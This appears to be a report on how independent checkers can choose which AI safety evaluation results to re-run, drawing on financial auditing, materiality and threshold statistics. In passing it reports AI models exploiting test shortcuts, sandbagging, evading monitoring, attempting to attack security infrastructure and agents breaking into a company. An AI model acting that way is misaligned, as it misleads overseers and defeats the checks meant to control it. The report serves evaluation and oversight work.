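# Choosing which AI evaluation results an independent checker should re-run first

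## Why an outside checker has to choose

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish at least some of the scores. They use these scores to decide which protections a model needs and whether to release it. But the same company designs, runs and marks the tests, which is a good reason for someone independent to repeat them. An independent checker can rarely repeat them all. The choice of which scores to check determines which mistakes the checker can find and limits what anyone can conclude about the rest.

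### From a test score to a safeguard level

In its simplest form, an evaluation is a series of questions or scenarios that a tester puts to a model, followed by an analysis of the responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives lay readers roughly this description. Tests of dangerous capabilities are now somewhat more complex. A current model can use tools, keep track of a long task and act inside a computer system, so the tester has to build what OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls a harness, the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and second tries. The tester also sets a budget, such as a number of attempts or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), then runs the model through the tasks and scores each attempt. The result is a number, often the share of tasks that the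 model solved.

An evaluation result depends on the test setup as well as the model. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget. Scoring can matter just as much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

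A score is hardly a claim without the conditions under which it was measured. From here on, a *reported result* is one score that a developer gives for one model version on one evaluation under stated conditions, together with the claim that the score supports. The *result list* contains all the reported results from which the checker selects.

Most of the claims that matter here concern a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules, or the law, require stronger safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process. The developer's own staff first assess whether a model crosses a threshold, for example by giving substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it does, the developer must apply protections, test whether they work, and judge whether the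 remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. A model's *safeguard level* is the set of protections the developer must apply to it, given the thresholds it has reached.

Developers tend to describe a threshold in words, but evaluation scores are numbers, so somebody has to decide which score corresponds to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test made of questions about laboratory protocols, which a developer might use because experts regard laboratory skill as the bottleneck in making a biological weapon. The developer has to judge whether the questions represent that bottleneck and are the right difficulty. After that, the comparison is close to mechanical. A score below the cut-off counts as evidence that the model can keep its present safeguard level, and a score above it triggers stronger protections. A score that is too low is the most worrying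 error, because the developer may then protect the model less than it should.

### What a re-run can settle

In a *re-run*, an outside checker repeats a developer's evaluation by the same method to see whether the reported result holds. The checker uses the developer's prompts and scoring rules on the same model version, or a nearly identical one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing and says it can reveal errors in how the developer carried out its own procedure, scores that shift with small changes in wording, and biases in scoring. A model's answers vary from run to run, so even two properly conducted runs will rarely match exactly. The checker therefore looks for a *discrepancy*, a difference between the reported result and the re-run that chance does not plausibly explain.

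In a review of methods, the reviewer reads the test's design and asks whether it measures what the developer claims, such as whether a set of hacking exercises tests real offensive skill or only a knack for puzzles. Because the reviewer doesn't run the test, they miss errors that appear only when it runs. A checker who re-runs the test can find those errors but miss flaws in the test itself. If the marking key has a wrong answer, the checker will use the same key and get the same wrong score, and the reported result will look sound.

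Some reviews assess a developer's whole argument. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, and gave its opinion on Anthropic's case about catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Such reviews are useful, but they aren't enough to show whether a particular score was right.

Checkers can also design their own tests. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams examined offensive hacking, planning for laboratory work and whether the model would deceive its overseers, among other things. New tests may reveal a danger that the developer never looked for, but they are less useful for checking a reported result. If a new test's result differs from the developer's, it isn't immediately clear whether the developer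 made a mistake or the two tests measure different things. Re-running the developer's test removes most of that ambiguity, so it deserves a place in a checker's budget even though it is the least inventive of these activities.

### Why nobody re-runs everything

Outside checkers are most obviously short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before its public release in September 2026. It narrowed its assessment to fit, but NPR reports that it then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days'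 notice. The work also tends to come late. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo worries mainly about dangers that arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, but late access is just as much of a problem for anyone hoping to repeat a long list of tests.

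Outside checkers do not necessarily get more time after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

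Computing cost also limits how much a checker can re-run. The Frontier Model Forum writes that comprehensive replication takes substantial time and computing resources, but it gives no figure for either. One attempt at the British hacking test may use 100 million tokens, so ten attempts may use a billion, and a checker needs repeated attempts to tell a discrepancy from luck. A multiple-choice test of biological knowledge would presumably use a small fraction of that, so the cost of a re-run depends heavily on the test.

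Qualified checkers are also scarce. The Forum wants a cybersecurity specialist for hacking tests and a biologist for tests on biological weapons. It wants them all to be able to handle the statistics and to be independent of the team that built the model. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the whole field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the developers during their career. A strict rule on independence would therefore leave even fewer checkers.

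Secrecy can prevent a re-run even when the checker has enough money. An exact re-run needs the exact prompts, the marking rules and the right version of the model, and the developer may regard any of these as a trade secret or as dangerous to share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for keeping some safety information from the public, and offers deep access for outside evaluators as the remedy. In negotiations over such access, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Another source said that the information a company treats as intellectual property can be the same information that bears on a model's risk. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. The checker may therefore be unable to re-run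 some results, and the developer has a large say in which ones.

### What an audit costs, and what it covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of what outside checking would cost. The paper, by several dozen researchers, proposes regular audits of the leading developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify, and gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

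| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What auditors would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
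| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a floor for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. Re-runs begin at the second level, where auditors would reproduce a sample of the developer's internal evaluations to verify that the developer conducted them as described. The same budget of about a million dollars also has to pay for attempts to break the model's protections, a search for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, interviews, and a review of how the company made its decisions. Brundage and colleagues don't say how much of the budget would go to re-runs.

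The paper gives a model sentence for the conclusion of such an audit, which begins, "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". This claims more than the method supports, because the auditors reproduced a sample and a reader could easily think they reproduced every evaluation. Elsewhere, the paper acknowledges that auditors at level 2 cannot detect problems in systems or processes they did not sample, long-running concealment, or training runs the company never disclosed, and that they have to assume the areas they sampled are representative. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends entirely on how they chose the sample. A sample of the most suspicious-looking results is unrepresentative by design, and one steered by the developer may be worse. The description of level 2 gives no rule for choosing the sample. The paper does include random sampling, but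 at the highest levels of assurance, as a check on logs and on the records of how a model was made.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors might re-run entire sets of evaluations when the risks are high and resources allow, but they more commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a decision threshold. If a developer reports that a model falls just below the threshold for autonomous AI research, for example, the Forum says that repeating those specific tests would help.

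These criteria are sensible, if fairly obvious. The passage is weak evidence of what checkers actually do, because it comes from the companies being checked and covers approaches that members have "used or considered", some of which may never have been used. It also gives a checker too little detail to follow as a procedure. The Forum does not define "surprising" or explain how to tell whether a result is safety-critical (what this report later calls material, meaning that a plausible error in the result would change a decision). It does not rank the three criteria for cases where the budget will not cover them all. It also does not set aside a random share, meaning a portion of the re-runs that the checker picks by chance, so a developer who knew the criteria could work out which of its results were unlikely to be repeated.

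### Outside checking in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the largest developers publicly promised outside checking, which had until then been a fairly marginal activity. Their promises cover who gets access, what checkers may see and what they may publish, but include little about how to choose which results to re-run.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord at the end of September. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and NPR's account of the document mentions no rule about which results the auditor should examine or repeat.

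The legal position is less clear. Brundage and colleagues list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that cover much the same risks as their proposed audits. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators to large developers but does not require them, and recommending an evaluator does not specify what the evaluator should re-run. NPR adds that no law yet mandates outside evaluation or sets its extent. That statement does not mention Illinois SB 315 or California's legislation on auditing, so it is too general to settle what either state requires.

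Anthropic has gone furthest among the companies in giving outside evaluators access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let them work inside the company with access like an employee's. The first partner was Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. METR followed in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.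 SecureBio has less access, for a review of one chapter of a risk report, and needs approval to publish.

None of these terms specifies where an evaluator should start. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods and criteria. If so, METR can re-run any result its access permits, and has to decide for itself which to re-run first.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. The post also reproduces parts of the announcement that bear on selection. METR is to study misbehaviour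 in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI chose the run, but METR is to set its own priorities within it and the agreed access. The pilot concentrates on whether models act as their developers intend and whether the safeguards work, more than on re-running scores for dangerous capabilities.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, comes closest to checking the developer's own tests. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review "select" internal evaluations for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not explain who selected them or why. The staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

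## Finding the results that decide a safeguard level

Developers publish a model's scores in several documents. The main one is the system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards, but scores also appear in launch posts, risk reports and later corrections. A checker therefore starts by collecting the scores in one place, then looks for the *material* results, those in which a plausible error would change a decision about safeguards, release or further training.

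### Building the result list

The list needs one row for each score that the developer compares with a threshold or uses to support a claim. A hacking test run at two token budgets gets two rows, because an error could affect one score and not the other. A score that supports two decisions gets one row that lists both, because one re-run would check the score for both.

As an example of a row, suppose a developer has tested a new model and reported 40 results. Result E is for a safeguard, a filter meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests. The filter blocked 98% of 500 such requests, and the developer's rules require at least 95% before release.

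| Field | Entry for result E |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version meant for release, with the filter on |
| Conditions | Filter at its release setting; one attempt per request |
| Number of items | 500 harmful requests |
| Score | 98% blocked (490 requests) |
| Threshold | At least 95% blocked |
| Decision supported | Release to the public |
| Source | Page and date of the system card; log of the run |

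A checker who skips one of these fields can easily mistake a change of conditions for an error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model, and Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who tried to reproduce a Mythos score on Fable could get a very different number without having found an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

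The row should record which edition of the threshold applied and the date of the score, because both thresholds and scores can change. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

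The list also has to include results from earlier models if the current conclusion depends on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its case on the claims that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying traits. If the Fable 5 results were wrong, the conclusion about Opus 5 would be in doubt, so the Opus 5 list should include those results.

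Linking all this to the underlying records has a small precedent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions, comes with a claim ledger, a spreadsheet that maps every number in the paper to a file and a line in that file. The ledger makes checking quick, but the author admits that independent human verification of the paper is only partial.

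Published documents won't be enough to fill in the list. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined whether readers could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using the information released with each claim. On a six-field rubric, only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the evaluation context.

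At that rate, a checker could verify about eight of the 40 invented results from public information and would have to ask the developer about the other 32. The true proportion could be quite different, because Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, its claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety, and a checker working inside a company sees more than the public does. A claim that outsiders can't verify may also still be true. But the obstacles closely match fields in the table. Ambiguous wording makes it unclear which decision a score supports, and an incomplete procedure leaves the conditions blank. The blanks in the list are therefore the first thing to send to the developer.

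Safety claims may be less well supported than average. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from the public testing project HELM. Mahule found that 38.1% of all the claims were well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims were. Mahule and Chaudhury used different scales, so the 38% here is not comparable with Chaudhury's 21%.

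The conditions are likely to be the hardest field to fill, but a checker can't repeat a hacking test without knowing details such as the token budget. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for the access, computing power, time and money available to them.

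### Results that the developer left out

A checker who selects only from the list of reported results can't find a result that the developer never reported. Financial auditors have the same problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, addresses it in paragraph .17 of its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor who suspects that a company has left sales out of its accounts can't find them by sampling the recorded sales. The auditor should instead sample a source that includes the missing sales, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale.

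For AI evaluations, the natural source is the run log, where a testing system records every evaluation run. The checker draws runs from the log, looks for each one in the published report, and asks why any are missing. Many explanations are innocent, such as a crash, a pilot run, or a setting that the developer later fixed. The concern is that a missing run gave a higher score on a dangerous ability than the one the developer published.

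Re-running a published result would rarely reveal that a developer ran the test several times and reported only the lowest score. Suppose the developer ran it five times and the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is 3 points. The lowest of five scores is on average about 3.5 points below the model's true average, so a re-run would tend to come out about 3.5 points higher. But the difference between two honest runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points (3 times the square root of 2), so the checker would see an unremarkable gap and pass the result. In the log, the checker would find five runs where the report has one.

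At least one company has such logs. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as saying it drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, including some from two partly trained versions of the model, to look for refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A checker could draw a similar sample to look for unreported results.

Because the developer keeps the log, a checker who relies on it won't see runs that were never recorded there. The accountant's shipping documents have the same weakness, but the customer who received the goods also has records. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the customer's records would be records of computing use, which could show that a large job ran on a certain day even if it isn't in the evaluation log. A short test of a few hundred questions would probably be too small to distinguish from other work on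 the same machines.

### What makes an error material

A complete list still doesn't tell the checker where to start. Auditors have long faced this problem, and they look for errors large or serious enough to matter to someone who relies on a company's accounts, rather than for every error. PCAOB explains that an auditor planning a sample sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error an account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. In one of its examples, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If the sample suggests total errors of about $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably comfortable that the real total is below the limit. If it suggests a total close to $50,000, the real total may well be over the limit.

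Many companies and auditors turned this into a fixed percentage, treating anything under 5% as immaterial. By the late 1990s, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), some companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage the earnings they reported. SEC staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which accepted 5% as a first step but said that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule of the Commission.

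The SEC's staff listed circumstances in which a small error can be material, and several apply to AI with little change. An error of 1% can turn a loss into a profit, much as an error of one point can put a score on the safe side of a cut-off. A small error can also hide a change in a trend, such as each new version of a model getting better at planning laboratory work. And it can hide a company's failure to comply with regulations or the terms of a loan. The equivalent for an AI developer is breaking the law or its own safety rules.

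In the bulletin, the SEC's staff also wanted auditors to consider errors together as well as one at a time, since several small ones can add up. They warned that errors in opposite directions don't excuse each other. If a company overstates its revenue, overstating its expenses by the same amount doesn't make the accounts sound. Likewise, a biology score that is too high doesn't make up for a hacking score that is too low.

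Many real errors don't affect which safeguards a model needs. In the change log of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered one score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 82.62% to 82.07%. It had flagged 11 cases in which the model found unintended solutions, and when it removed the leaks and re-ran those problems, only five were still correct. Anthropic was right to publish the correction, but a change of about half a percentage point in a web-search score probably doesn't affect any safeguard.

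### Changing each result to see whether the decision changes

To apply this test to AI evaluations, the checker starts from the developer's decisions, such as "release the model" or "keep the present safeguard level". For each decision, the checker writes down the developer's rule for making it and the results the developer cites in support. The checker then changes each result by a plausible error, in the direction that weakens the case for the decision, and applies the rule again. If the decision changes, the result is material.

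Anthropic's August *Risk Report* already divides part of its argument into numbered claims, which gives a checker a starting point. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model's hidden tendency to act against its developers' intentions in every setting) is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support it, covering experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, these models' own training, and the alignment assessment. A checker can match results to each sub-claim and trace which higher-level claims an error would affect.

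Choosing the size of the error takes more thought. The relevant errors are the ones a re-run could reveal, such as a wrong setting, the wrong version of the model or a mistake in copying the score. A re-run may not reveal sandbagging, because the model may sandbag again. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when the company's testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The checker should choose a plausible error size for each type of test before seeing which results it would make material. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a size that produces a convenient list.

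Result E shows why this test must cover more than chance variation. For a score of 98% on 500 requests, the standard error is the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 500, or about 0.63 percentage points. The score is 3 points above its limit, or nearly five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for why E passed. A checker who looked only at how close scores were to a threshold would probably not re-run E.

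But the standard error doesn't account for mistakes in running the test. In the reported run, 10 harmful requests got through. With 16 more, the filter would have blocked 474 of 500, or 94.8%, and the developer's rules would have forbidden release. If someone had set the filter more strictly for the test than for the product, it could easily have blocked 16 requests that the product would let through. Such mistakes are ordinary, as OpenAI's HealthBench correction suggests. Release depends on E alone, so none of the other 39 results could make up for the mistake, and E belongs among the results to re-run. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to examine individually any item for which accepting sampling risk isn't justified, including one whose error could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement.

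### Decisions that rest on several tests

Most decisions rest on more than one result. The number of results is a poor guide to how secure a decision is, because much depends on how the developer combines them.

| Developer's rule | Reported decision | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| One test above its cut-off is enough to cross the threshold | Not crossed | One score that is much too low |
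| One test above its cut-off is enough to cross the threshold | Crossed | Scores that are much too high on every test above its cut-off |
| Every test must be above its cut-off to cross the threshold | Not crossed | Scores that are much too low on every test below its cut-off |
| Every test must be above its cut-off to cross the threshold | Crossed | One score that is much too high |

Suppose a developer runs three tests of how much a model can help with biological weapons. All three scores fall below their cut-offs, but each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong by enough to hide a high score. If one high score is enough to cross the threshold, there is about a 14% chance that errors have hidden a crossing, and all three results are material. If the threshold requires high scores on all three tests, a crossing is hidden only if all three results are wrong. The chance of that is 1 in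 8,000, and no single result is material.

The 1 in 8,000 figure assumes that the three tests fail independently, but they may share a harness, a grader or a wrongly configured copy of the model. If one shared fault accounts for the whole 5%, all three scores fail together, and the chance of a wrong decision rises to 1 in 20. The SEC staff's advice to consider errors together is most useful here. The checker should change the results that share a component as a group and, if the decision changes, re-run at least one of them. The cheapest one to re-run will often be enough, since the purpose is to test the shared component.

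### Decisions that rest on judgment

Staff surveys and expert opinions fit this procedure less well. A developer may ask its researchers how much faster they work with AI, and use the answer to decide whether AI has transformed its research. A checker could repeat the survey, but the researchers may remember their earlier answers and will know why they are being asked again. The SEC's staff tell auditors to consider whether an item can be measured precisely or is an estimate, and how imprecise any estimate is. A survey figure likewise needs a much wider plausible error than a multiple-choice score.

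Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview is a good example, though the details come second-hand from a reader's published notes, *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*. Anthropic used an index of general capability to measure how much faster its models had been improving. The new pace was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the date from which Anthropic counted the change. Because that range starts below two, the measurement could not settle whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that AI wasn't responsible for the acceleration. It attributed the gains to advances by human researchers, and argued that a roughly fourfold increase in productivity doesn't produce a fourfold increase in progress.

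A 10% change in the slope would not alter that conclusion. It depended on attributing the gains to human researchers, which no evaluation measures directly. The attribution should have its own row on the list, marked as impossible to re-run. The checker can still ask for the cases in which Anthropic traced a gain to a person, and read some of them. It would also help if the decision-makers wrote down, before any re-run, what score would have changed their minds. If they can't name one, the score probably had little effect on their decision.

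### What decided the safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) contains three such determinations. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, the threshold for help with new kinds. It also finds no sustained doubling in the pace of its development work that it can attribute to AI.

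CB-1 is the least urgent to check. Anthropic has already applied the same expanded biological safeguards that it uses for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If a test behind CB-1 gave too high a score, the model has more protection than it needs, and a score that was too low wouldn't change the decision. The determination may not depend on new scores anyway. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treated that model as past every threshold that earlier models had passed. Once a model has reached CB-1, it is more valuable to re-run the tests that show whether its biological safeguards work.

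CB-2 is different because an error there could leave a model with too little protection. Anthropic based its conclusion on two findings. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical evaluations, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. The decision therefore depended on the results that showed these weaknesses in each model. An Opus 5.5 score that was too low could hide an improvement.

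How much any one weakness matters depends on what "disqualifying" means. If each weakness is enough by itself to keep a model below CB-2, Anthropic would have to be wrong about all of them for the decision to change, so no single re-run is urgent. If the model is disqualified only by the weaknesses together, an error about any one could change the decision. A checker should ask Anthropic which it means before paying laboratory specialists.

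Three pieces of evidence support the finding on research pace. Anthropic judges the model to be at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in research ability and far from able to replace the company's own scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI, and the results of outside tests matched the finding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators who tested the model before release.

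The internal measures seem the most important of the three because they bear directly on the doubling, and the Mythos Preview case suggests that interpreting them depends heavily on attribution. Checking them means going through the data and recalculating, which is closer to an audit than a re-run. Automated tests of autonomous work may have mattered very little. Mowshowitz complained in July that Anthropic's tests of this kind were fully saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum, and that the company was "going on vibes". If that is still true, re-running those tests would use a lot of computing power and change nothing. The outside tests may also provide fairly weak support. In one test, according to the reader's notes, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of research, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. With only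 five insights to find, one lucky guess can change the score a lot.

### What decided the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that Astra had crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

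According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI cites Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known vulnerabilities. The company worried about contamination (the model may have seen the answers in training), so it built a second set of 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI also cites expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra turned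 them into attacks that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

The perfect score on ExploitBench is probably the least important of these results, though the easiest to quote, because ExploitBench tests known flaws and OpenAI's first condition is about unknown ones. If a re-run gave 85%, the expert-led assessments would still support the designation. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the whole investigation, but the expert-led work comes closest to what the condition requires. Applying the condition to that work still required judging whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems, and whether the experts guided the model too much for it to count as working without human help. A checker would learn more from the transcripts of the expert-led sessions than from another run of ExploitBench.

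An error in the designation would also be on the side of caution. OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, but the error wouldn't leave a dangerous model without protection. An error in the release decision could, and that decision depends on different results.

OpenAI writes that its safeguards must cover both malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes unprompted. Release required both, so a serious error about either could reverse the decision. The main result on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For unprompted actions, OpenAI reports tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. How strongly that zero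 supports a low true rate depends on the number of tests, since no attempts in 20 tests would be compatible with a rate as high as 14%, while none in 300 would put it below about 1%.

Neither figure is quite like result E, because refusals are one layer of protection, with classifiers and monitoring behind them, and OpenAI doesn't name a refusal rate that Astra had to reach. If a re-run gave a rate of 85%, an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have postponed the release. These results are candidates for re-running, but the checker first needs to know how well the other layers perform when Astra fails to refuse.

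The results that shape a decision may also come earlier than the ones in the final report. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) cites preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability as one of the company's reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. A checker who lists only the results in the September 3 system card could easily miss that evidence.

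### Whether materiality works without money

An accountant might object to using the word "materiality" here, because the concept depends on errors having a common unit. Financial errors are measured in dollars, so an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a twentieth of the items can project $60,000 for the whole account, as in an example from the PCAOB, and compare that total with the tolerable misstatement. Evaluation errors have no common unit, so adding a three-point error on a hacking test to a two-point error on a biology test gives a meaningless total.

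The objection is partly right. A checker can't add up errors across different tests or set one tolerable error for the whole list. Ranking two material results is also hard when one could reverse a release and the other a decision to continue training, because the checker has to judge which mistake would do more harm.

But auditors rely on dollar amounts less than the objection assumes. The SEC's staff define a material error as one that would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report, and they say no formula can settle whether an error is material. The dollar size of an error only helps an auditor estimate whether it would affect that judgment. Most investors never write down their decision and cut-off in advance, but AI developers often do, so for a result like E the checker can test directly whether an error would change the decision.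 The procedure is much weaker where a developer has published a threshold in words without a cut-off. A cautious checker should then treat the result as material until the developer commits, in writing and before the re-run, to a score that would have changed its decision.

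## Results just below a capability threshold

When a developer has committed to a capability threshold, the checker can start with the scores that fall just below it. A small error in one of these scores is enough to change the decision, so they are more likely than most to be material. The developer also gains from a score below the threshold, because the model then needs fewer safeguards and can probably go on sale sooner. Even if nobody cheats, a team that gets the low score it hoped for may stop looking for mistakes, when it might have looked harder after a high score.

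The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating results near a threshold but gives no way to measure nearness. Percentage points, the obvious choice, are a poor measure.

### Measuring the gap

Imagine giving the model an endless supply of questions like the ones in the test. The share it would get right is its true score. The reported score differs from the true score by luck, because the developer happened to use these particular questions and the model happened to answer them as it did. If the model got a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is

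√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The checker then expresses the distance to the threshold in standard errors:

*z* = (threshold − score) ÷ standard error

The chance that the true score reaches the threshold is roughly 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. This assumes that luck is the only source of error and is normally distributed, and that the checker had no reason beforehand to expect one true score more than another.

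Result A in the invented list of 40 is a score of 57% on 100 questions, against a threshold of 60%. Its standard error is 4.95 points, so the 3-point gap is only 0.61 standard errors, and there is about a 27% chance that the true score is at least 60%. The table gives the same calculation for results B and C, and for A if the test had been 20 times as long.

| Result | Score | Threshold | Items | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance of reaching the threshold |
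|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 60% | 100 questions | 4.95 points | 0.61 | 27% |
| A, longer test | 57% | 60% | 2,000 questions | 1.11 points | 2.71 | 0.3% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 30 tasks | 8.94 points | 1.12 | 13% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 50 tasks | 6.48 points | 3.09 | 0.1% |

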